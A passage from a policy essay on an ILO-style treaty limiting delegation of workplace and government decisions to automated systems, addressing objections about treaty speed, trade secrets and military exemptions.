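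### Speed, secrecy and military use

One objection is that AI changes faster than any treaty. OnLabor recounts that an ILO expert meeting on platform work in October 2022 ended without conclusions after employers walked out. Negotiations in 2025 produced little beyond definitions and scope, and the convention was not adopted until June 2026. Allowing for ratification and reporting, at least six years would pass between the 2022 meeting and the Experts' first comment, and several generations of AI systems will have been replaced by then.

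A rule about who decides does not depend on the kind of software, so it can stay in place as AI changes. The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains that the Convention never mentions artificial intelligence but covers automated systems that may use it. Tests and technical details do go out of date, but members can revise those separately. Under the ILO's Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, states normally have two years to object to an amendment of its technical code. The amendment takes effect six months after that period ends, unless more than 40 per cent of the ratifying states, representing at least 40 per cent of their shipping tonnage, have objected. An AI treaty could copy this with a shorter period for objections. This approach helps less in the years before a treaty exists, when companies and ministries may build their work around automated decisions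 and make the rule more expensive to adopt.

Companies will also object that examining their systems would expose trade secrets, and Convention No. 193 itself requires states to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. Most of the checks described here don't require revealing trade secrets. A reviewer doesn't need to see the software's code to run invented files through an agency's queue, count rejections or ask how long officers had for each file. De Stefano argues that a system too opaque to explain is impossible to control, audit or correct, which is a fair answer to a company that refuses to explain at all.

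The objection is stronger when the software looks for fraud, because people could use the exact rules to avoid detection. A platform could tell a courier which three deliveries it recorded as missing, so the courier can dispute them, and disclose the threshold only to a reviewer bound to confidentiality.

Military use is the hardest case. An army that waits for a human to approve each response may lose to one that does not, so the pressure to delegate is probably strongest in war. Governments are also least likely to show foreigners their targeting records, and soldiers who object rarely have a union to complain for them. The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence, and a delegation limit with ILO-style supervision would almost certainly leave out weapons too. Limits on automated warfare would need a separate arms treaty with much stronger inspection.

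The wording of the exemption would still matter. Convention No. 29, for example, exempts conscripts' military work but not their work on farms or roads. A delegation limit could likewise exempt the use of weapons without exempting everything a defence ministry does. A human would still have to make the decision to dismiss a cook at an army base, and a government could not avoid review of its welfare fraud software by giving it to the security services.
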